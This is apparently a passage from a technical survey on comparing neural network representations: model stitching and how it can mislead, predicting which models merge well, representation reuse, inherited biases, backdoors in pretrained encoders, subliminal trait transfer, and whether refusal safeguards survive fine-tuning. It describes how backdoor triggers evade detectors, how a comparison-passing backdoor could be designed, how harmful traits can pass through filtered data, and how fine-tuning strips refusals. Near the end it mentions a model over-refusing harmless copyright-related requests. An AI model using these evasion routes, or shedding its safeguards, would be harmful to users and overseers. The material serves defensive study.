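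The guarantee requires an exact match, which real models don't provide. For partial matches, Almudévar and Ortega measured how much of each representation's variance the other could explain, and took the lower figure. They did this for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. As the figure approached 1, it became almost certain that one model's later layers could use the other's representation and keep more than 95% of their usual accuracy. Many pairs with low figures also kept more than 95%.

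These results suggest that trained image classifiers seldom depend on tiny features, but a score based on variance can't rule out that dependence. In the four-picture example, a alone explains 99% of the variance of (a, 0.1b) but contains no information about the background. The experiments also included only networks trained on labelled images, none of them transformers, and compared networks only with others of the same general type.

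Representations that are similar for a detailed task are also similar for coarser versions of it. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on a dataset with 100 classes that form 20 larger groups. With few exceptions, pairs of representations were at least as similar for the groups as for the classes. Similarity for a coarse task doesn't imply similarity for a more detailed one. For example, two models may both separate vehicles from electronics but differ greatly in how they represent bikes and scooters.

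### Joining one model's early layers to another's later ones

Model stitching tests whether one model's later layers can use another model's representation. The analyst cuts both networks at a chosen layer and feeds the output of the first part of one, the front model, into the last part of the other, the end model. A small layer between them, the only part that is trained, translates one representation into the other. This layer is usually an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a table of weights and adds a constant. If the end model is 90% accurate by itself and the stitched network is 87% accurate, stitching keeps about 97% of the end model's accuracy.

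*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to train the layer between the two models. Task loss matching adjusts the layer until the stitched network gives the right answers, or the same answers as the end model. Direct matching makes the translated activations as close as possible to those the end model would have produced, regardless of the network's answers.

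When the target model is a fine-tuned copy of the source model, analysts can sometimes join the two without the extra layer. They reset all the target model's early layers to their source weights, as in the resetting tests described earlier, so that the source model's early layers feed directly into the target model's later layers.

A successful stitch shows that the front model's representation contains information the end model's later layers can use after a simple translation. The reverse stitch may still fail. In the four-picture example, a network that needs only a can use the representation (a, 0.1b), but a network that needs b cannot use a representation containing only a. Almudévar and Ortega found large differences between the two directions in many real pairs, so they recommend testing both and reporting the worse result.

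The stitching layer may also account for some of the accuracy. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this by stitching from a network with random weights. If stitching from the random network gives 60% accuracy and stitching from the source model gives 65%, the source model's features have added little.

Stitching can detect losses that CKA misses. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) took networks that label every pixel of an image and compared them before and after they learned new classes. For two training methods designed to limit forgetting, CKA showed only small changes in the later part of the network, but stitching showed a severe loss of functional similarity, so the small changes in activation had evidently affected how the network worked.

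### When a successful stitch misleads

The flexibility that makes stitching possible can also hide differences between models. Suppose every bike is red and every phone is blue in the images used to train the layer connecting the two models. The front model detects red and the end model detects wheels. The layer can learn to translate "red" into "wheels", and the stitched network will classify these images perfectly. This success doesn't mean the models use the same information, and the network would fail on a blue bike.

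Smith, Mannering and Marcu reported this kind of failure in *Functional alignment can mislead* (2025). According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026), Smith and colleagues showed that networks trained to rely on different visual cues, such as colour, could still be stitched together, and that the layer between them could exploit a cue neither network had seen.

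In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Balogh and Jelasity compared layers within one network and found that task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to another layer than to itself. They argue that task loss matching raises accuracy by producing activations unlike any the end model normally receives. Direct matching did not have this problem, and they recommend it as a compromise between comparing representations and comparing behaviour.

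Athanasiadis and colleagues found that direct matching alone is not enough. They trained one network on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and another on copies with added pixels whose colour indicated the class. The second network relied on these pixels and did barely better than chance on unaltered photographs. Yet when they stitched the second network's early layers to the first network's later ones, the deeper layers appeared highly compatible under every training method they tried, including direct matching.

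Their repair tests what the front model ignores. For each training picture, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the front model represents the noise and the picture almost identically. They then train the layer between the two models on these synthetic images, so that the stitched network responds to them as the end model does alone, and test the network on real pictures.

If both networks use the same information, the end model should also represent as a cat any synthetic image that the front model represents as a cat. If the front model detects only coloured pixels, the image may contain nothing else that resembles a cat. The end model's response to it is then useless as a guide, and the stitched network should fail on real pictures.

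The network that relied on coloured pixels failed this test, and agreement fell quickly to chance. Agreement fell less for networks trained on ordinary photographs, such as one that differed from the end model only in its random starting weights. The repaired method also largely stopped the layer in between from exploiting new cues. As a check, the researchers trained this layer on the synthetic images with the true class labels instead of the end model's responses. The layer then behaved much as in ordinary stitching, so the images had kept enough information about the classes.

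They also revisited an earlier claim that ordinary networks are functionally similar to networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Ordinary stitching supported the claim, but the repaired method showed clear differences. The most similar pair was two networks that had both been trained to resist adversarial examples.

A low score from the repaired method is harder to interpret than a high one. The synthetic images begin as noise and may look nothing like photographs, so the end model may respond oddly to them even if both networks use the same cues on real pictures. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check their results against. They also found no training method that was best for every type of network, and tested only image classifiers.

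An analyst who already suspects a particular cue can run a simpler test. They stitch the networks using ordinary pictures, then measure accuracy on pictures where the cue doesn't match the object, such as blue bikes and red phones.

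## Whether a comparison can show that reuse is safe

Reuse is safe when the target model performs well enough in the new domain, has inherited no serious defect from the source model, and still has its safeguards after adaptation. A model can meet two of these conditions and fail the third. For example, a fine-tuned chat model might answer customers' questions accurately and have no hidden defect, but no longer refuse harmful requests.

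The claims also need different evidence. An engineer needs labelled examples from the target domain to show that the model performs well there. An inherited defect may appear only on inputs missing from both the source and target data, so someone has to guess what those inputs are. Safeguards can weaken with each further round of training, so testing them only before that training isn't enough.

### Predicting which models will combine well

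The best results on performance come from a related problem, choosing which two pretrained models to combine. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) introduces COMPASS, a score that can be computed before any training, and applies it to alignment and merging. Alignment fits a small adapter between a frozen image model and a frozen language model so that pictures can be matched with captions. Merging averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same source model for different tasks.

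The engineer first runs both models on a small probe set, such as 1,024 pictures with captions. The ease is the average overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model and its ten nearest in the other.

The second part of the score, the ceiling, estimates how much agreement the models' type of training allows. For alignment, the ceiling is the image model's average overlap with a set of language models. For merging, it is 1 minus the source model's average overlap with other pretrained image models, so a more unusual source model scores higher. COMPASS multiplies the ease by the ceiling and ranks the candidates by the product.

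Gröger and colleagues then checked the rankings against 72 alignments and 392 merges. For alignment, COMPASS correlated with retrieval accuracy at 0.90 and 0.91 on two sets of photographs. For merging, it correlated at 0.70 with the share of accuracy that the merged models kept, and the best merge ranked fifth. Scoring all 190 pairs of 19 image models and 10 language models took about 21 minutes, while aligning and testing them all would take at least 86 hours.

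The team also compared four similarity measures on identical inputs. These are rank correlations with the final results:

| Measure | Alignment | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Rank correlation of distances | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Linear CKA | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Neighbour overlap was clearly the best measure for alignment, but only slightly better than Procrustes similarity for merging. The results also depend on how they are calculated. In the paper's main analysis, neighbour overlap alone reached 0.87 for alignment and 0.66 for merging.

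Much of COMPASS's success at merging comes from distinguishing good source models from bad ones. About 74% of the variation in retained accuracy was between source models. Among merges from a single source model, the median correlation between the score and retained accuracy was only 0.28, with a range of −0.13 to 0.75. The score would therefore be much less useful to an engineer who has already chosen a source model.

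A simple regression on the models' type, size and tasks, trained on earlier combinations of similar models, predicted the results better than COMPASS, with correlations of 0.94 for alignment and 0.91 for merging. It did badly on types of training missing from its data, where the correlations were 0.46 and −0.54. Comparing representations is therefore most useful for kinds of model that have no past results to learn from.

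In one of the paper's smaller tests, a direct comparison of source and target models indicated that retrieval accuracy had fallen, but not by how much. Further training on image classification lowered CLIP's average overlap with the language models, and retrieval accuracy fell too. In the smallest of three versions, overlap fell from 0.138 to 0.109 and accuracy from 39.6% to 31.9%. In the middle version, overlap fell by almost the same amount, from 0.147 to 0.117, but accuracy fell only from 57.9% to 54.8%.

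A ranking also does not show whether the best candidate is good enough. Merges that were above the median in both ease and ceiling kept 84% of their original accuracy on average, which would be too low for many uses. The tests measured average performance on standard datasets, so a high-scoring pair could still fail on a particular hospital's scans.

### Reuse depends on the next task

*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) argues that no single number can describe how reusable a representation is, because different tasks need different information. It defines reuse relative to a family of future tasks. Two inputs belong to the same group if they have the same answer on every task in the family, and a representation must keep the groups distinct to support the whole family.

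Telling bikes from phones requires dividing the four webcam pictures used earlier into two groups. If the family of tasks also includes telling light backgrounds from dark ones, it requires four groups. Adding a task can split groups but never merge them, so a representation that was adequate for one family may be inadequate for a larger one.

Two inputs are enough to show the impossibility result. Suppose a source model gives exactly the same representation to a phone with an intact screen and a phone with a cracked one. It labels both as phones, which is correct for its original task. A repair company wants to reuse the frozen representation to find cracked screens. Any rule that uses only the representation must give both pictures the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. If the model gives every phone this representation and 10% of the phones are cracked, no such rule can have an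 error rate below 10%.

High accuracy on the original task would not reveal this problem. A perfect similarity score between two models would not reveal it either, since both may have lost the same distinction. The result assumes that the encoder stays frozen. Fine-tuning the whole network on pictures of cracked screens could restore the distinction, because the cracks are still visible in the pixels.

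The paper's experiments show that performance on the source task may reveal little about reuse. In nine pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network learned only the source task and the other received extra training to keep certain distinctions recoverable. The average gap between the paired networks on the source task was 0.0036. With a few labelled examples of each new task, the networks with extra training scored 0.17 higher.

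The extra training did not help with every kind of task. On pictures of simple coloured shapes, networks with and without it were all 100% accurate on the source task. On new tasks that did not depend on the protected distinctions, the networks with extra training did worse, scoring 0.604 against 0.641. The gap shrank to 0.003 when the networks were given all the available labels, so an engineer with plenty of target labels may have less reason to worry about which representation to start from.

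Information can also remain in a representation without being usable. Meng and colleagues applied reversible transformations to one frozen representation. The reuse score stayed at 0.41 when every image had the same transformation, but fell to 0.18 when eight different transformations were spread over the images and to 0.02 when the transformation varied from image to image. Undoing the transformations restored the original score, which shows that the information had remained.

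Domain shift can have a similar effect, as the probes for position in AquaWorld and WestWorld suggested. CKA can miss such changes because it ignores rotations. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found high CKA between two vision transformers pretrained on different data, but their activations pointed in almost unrelated directions until one set was rotated to fit the other.

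Keeping more information can make reuse harder if the new final layer is simple. Suppose the new task is to decide whether two yes-or-no features differ. A linear classifier can be right every time if the representation contains only this answer. If the representation instead contains the two features themselves, it has more information, but a linear classifier gets at least one of the four combinations wrong.

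An engineer who wants to use this theory first has to name the future tasks. The direct way to test reuse on those tasks is to collect some labelled examples and measure performance. An internal comparison is more useful afterwards, to find out whether a poor result comes from lost information or from information in a form that the final layer can't use.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

A source model may rely on a feature that should not affect the answer. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that such biases can persist after adaptation, even when the target data have been adjusted to remove them. They showed this with biases they planted and with biases that arose from ordinary pretraining on datasets such as ImageNet.

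A source model's bias might survive fine-tuning. Suppose the model has learned to treat tennis balls as evidence of dogs. If the target data contain no tennis balls, this link doesn't affect the training loss, so fine-tuning may not remove it. The target model may do well on all its test pictures but still label a cat with a tennis ball as a dog.

*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also found inherited biases, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with almost no loss of performance. This is encouraging for biases that developers know about, but they would have to suspect a bias, such as the link between tennis balls and dogs, before they could correct it this way.

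Comparing the source and target models would probably not reveal an inherited bias, because these comparisons are meant to find changes and the bias stayed the same. The bias would slightly raise a similarity score, and a crosscoder would list it among the shared latents. An analyst might even count an inherited tennis-ball detector as successful feature reuse.

A third model can help if it doesn't have the bias. In the experiment with pink squares on pictures of eiders, RSVC found the unwanted concept because the second network had learned not to use the square. Two models pretrained on ImageNet may well share its biases, though, so the third model should have learned from different data. The analyst would still have to decide which differences are defects. A simpler test for a suspected bias is to photograph the same cats with and without a tennis ball and compare the model's predictions.

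### Backdoors in pretrained encoders

An attacker can plant a defect called a backdoor in a model. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen when someone builds a classifier on a downloaded encoder. The attacker may have tampered with the encoder, the training images for the new task, or both.

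An internal comparison might seem a good way to find tampered training images, since they could form a separate group in the model's representations. The team tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with a trigger on 20% of the images in one class. The table shows the share of these images that three detectors found, and how often the trigger still worked after the user had removed the flagged images and trained the classifier:

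| Detector | Patch: found | Patch: trigger works | Faint overlay: found | Faint overlay: trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92% | – | 89% |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 76% | 0% | 82% |
| Spectral signatures | 50% | 59% | 64% | 39% |
| SPECTRE | 22% | 75% | 29% | 69% |

Activation clustering found most of the images with a patch but none with a faint overlay. Spectral signatures weakened the triggers more but also flagged about 37% of the clean images.

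Researchers designed these detectors for networks that learn entirely from the tampered data. Zhang and colleagues consider users who can train only the last few layers. In this case the tampered images are hard to tell apart from the clean ones, probably because the encoder never learned to treat the trigger as important. The final layers can still learn to respond to it.

If the attacker has tampered with the encoder itself, comparing it with a clean version on ordinary images would show almost no difference, because the attacker aims to make the two behave alike on those images. The neuron that responds only to a sticker poses the same problem.

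*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the comparison while the encoder is in use. For each new image, it checks whether the suspect encoder's representation fits those of several trusted encoders, such as DINOv2 and CLIP. A small network learns to make this judgement from clean images, without any examples of the trigger. In its positive training examples, all the encoders' representations come from the same image. In its negative examples, the suspect encoder's representation comes from one image and the trusted encoders' representations come from another.

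Suppose a picture of a dog contains the trigger and the suspect encoder represents it as a truck. The trusted encoders still represent it as a dog, so the fit is poor and the system can reject the image. A second version of the method replaces the suspect representation with one that fits the trusted encoders' representations better.

Chen and colleagues prove that the average difference in fit between mismatched and matched images is at least as large as the information that the suspect and trusted encoders share. But the proof concerns mismatches made by pairing images at random, and a trigger that makes the encoder confuse two similar dog breeds could produce a much smaller mismatch. The defence also relies on the trusted encoders not responding to the trigger.

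Comparison can expose a backdoor only on an input that activates it. An engineer could run this system as a safeguard while the encoder is in use, but a clean result on ordinary images before release would not show that the encoder has no backdoors.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Defects can enter a model through data that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, it acquired the same preference. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way, even after the researchers filtered any visible sign of them out of the data. The effect generally depended on both models having the same starting point.

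A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why the subject of the data matters so little. Call the first model the teacher and the second the student. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount v from the common starting point. Let J be the table that gives the effect of small changes in the weights on the outputs for the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJv, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with v is

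η‖Jv‖²,

which can't be negative. A small step therefore moves the student in roughly the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument does not work for models with different starting points, because the same change in the weights would have different effects in each.

An internal comparison can reveal this effect when reading the training data doesn't. For example, activation differences and Delta-Crosscoder both detected the preference for cats that the model had acquired after training on number sequences. The comparison works because the student acquired the trait during fine-tuning, so its starting model doesn't have it. If a developer then used the student as the source for another model, both models would have the trait, and it would no longer show up as a difference.

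Mixing the number sequences with unrelated data could also hide the trait, since such mixing made the traces of narrow fine-tuning much weaker.

### Safeguards after further training

Near the end of a chat model's development, its developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. Further fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even if the new data are harmless. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model could inherit more durable safeguards from another model.

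The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a small language model whose developers had included safety material in its pretraining. The main student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining. In the team's method, the student writes a reply to a prompt and, at each token, learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The student also trains on ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities.

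The researchers then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests before and after. The last column gives average accuracy on four tests of general ability:

| Source of the model's safeguards | Complied before | Complied after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pretraining | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
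| Teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| SafeLM, using the teacher's replies | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| SafeLM, using the student's replies | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

Every model looked safe before the mathematics training. Afterwards, the student trained on its own replies complied with harmful requests about a third as often as the one with ordinary safety training. The compliance rate of the student trained on SafeLM's replies rose from 0.31% to 15.47%, so its low initial rate did not show that it would stay safe.

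In a larger student, Llama-3.2-3B, the version taught by SafeLM complied slightly more often than the version with ordinary safety training before the mathematics problems (1.70% against 0.55%), but less often after them (11.57% against 18.74%). A developer who chose between them using only the first test would have picked the one with less durable safeguards.

Training on enough harmful data removed the inherited safeguards. The team replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe questions and answers, then tested the models on a different set of harmful questions. With no unsafe data, the student taught by SafeLM complied 21.4% of the time and the one with ordinary safety training 38.4%. With 10% unsafe data, they complied 51.0% and 57.4% of the time. From 20% upwards the two students differed little, although the safety-pretrained model itself complied only 23.2% of the time at 20%.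 The student had therefore inherited only part of its teacher's robustness.

A closer comparison before the mathematics training might have distinguished the students. Shang and colleagues measured how the probability of a harmful word had changed at places where the original SmolLM2 would write one. The probability fell sharply in the safety-pretrained model and in the student that had learned from its own replies, but hardly changed after ordinary safety training.

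This pattern matches the later results, but both of the more robust models strongly suppress the five published words. To show that the measure predicts which safeguards will last, the team would have to choose the words in advance and test new models. The study also used only one safety-pretrained teacher.

Comparing the models' internals could help explain a loss of safeguards, for example by showing whether a latent that controls refusals has weakened. But the most direct test is to send harmful requests to the model after its final round of training. If a customer will fine-tune the model again, the developer should fine-tune a copy in the same way and test the copy.

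### Screening and clearance

An imperfect comparison can still be worth running as a screening step, because thorough tests are expensive. Suppose a company has 100 adapted models, of which 10 are unsafe. A comparison flags 80% of the unsafe models and 20% of the safe ones, or 8 + 18 = 26 models. The company would find 8 of the 10 unsafe models by testing these 26, compared with 2.6 on average by testing 26 chosen at random.

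A comparison can also lead to tests that nobody had thought of, as it did with the copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. A list of harmful requests written in advance would probably have missed this behaviour, since the main problem is that the model refuses harmless requests. False alarms take some time to test but do little other harm.

Clearing the other 74 models means releasing them without further tests, and two of them are unsafe. The share of unsafe models has fallen from 10% to 2.7%, which may be low enough for an app that sorts holiday photographs but not for one that reads X-rays.

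The unsafe models that a comparison misses are also unlikely to be a random sample of unsafe models, because comparisons are bad at finding certain defects, such as biases that fine-tuning didn't change and backdoors whose trigger wasn't in the probe set. An attacker who knows which comparison the company uses can design a backdoor to pass it.

The 80% and 20% in this example are invented. To rely on a comparison to clear models for reuse, the company would need to know how often models that pass it later fail, and a good record can still leave that rate uncertain. Suppose the company has approved 50 models on the basis of a comparison and none has failed. If the true failure rate is p and the models are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.058, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could be as high as about 6%. To bring this upper limit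 below 1%, the company would need 299 approved models with no failures.

Even the 6% limit assumes that the company would have noticed every failure. If it notices only half of them, the limit doubles to about 12%. The 50 models also may not be independent. If they all come from five source models and inherit the same defects, the company may in effect have only five cases, and the limit rises to 45%.

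A record of no failures might also have little to do with the comparison. If only 3% of all adapted models are unsafe, a company that approved 50 at random would have a 22% chance of seeing no failures. To find out whether the comparison helps, the company would also have to test some of the models it rejected and check whether they fail more often than those it approved.

The same arithmetic is a reason to test each model directly. If a model correctly labels 299 randomly chosen pictures from its new domain, its error rate on such pictures is below 1% at 95% confidence. Labelling 299 pictures is much easier than finding 299 adapted models whose safety is already known. But random pictures from the new domain are unlikely to include a secret trigger, so this test would not rule out a backdoor.
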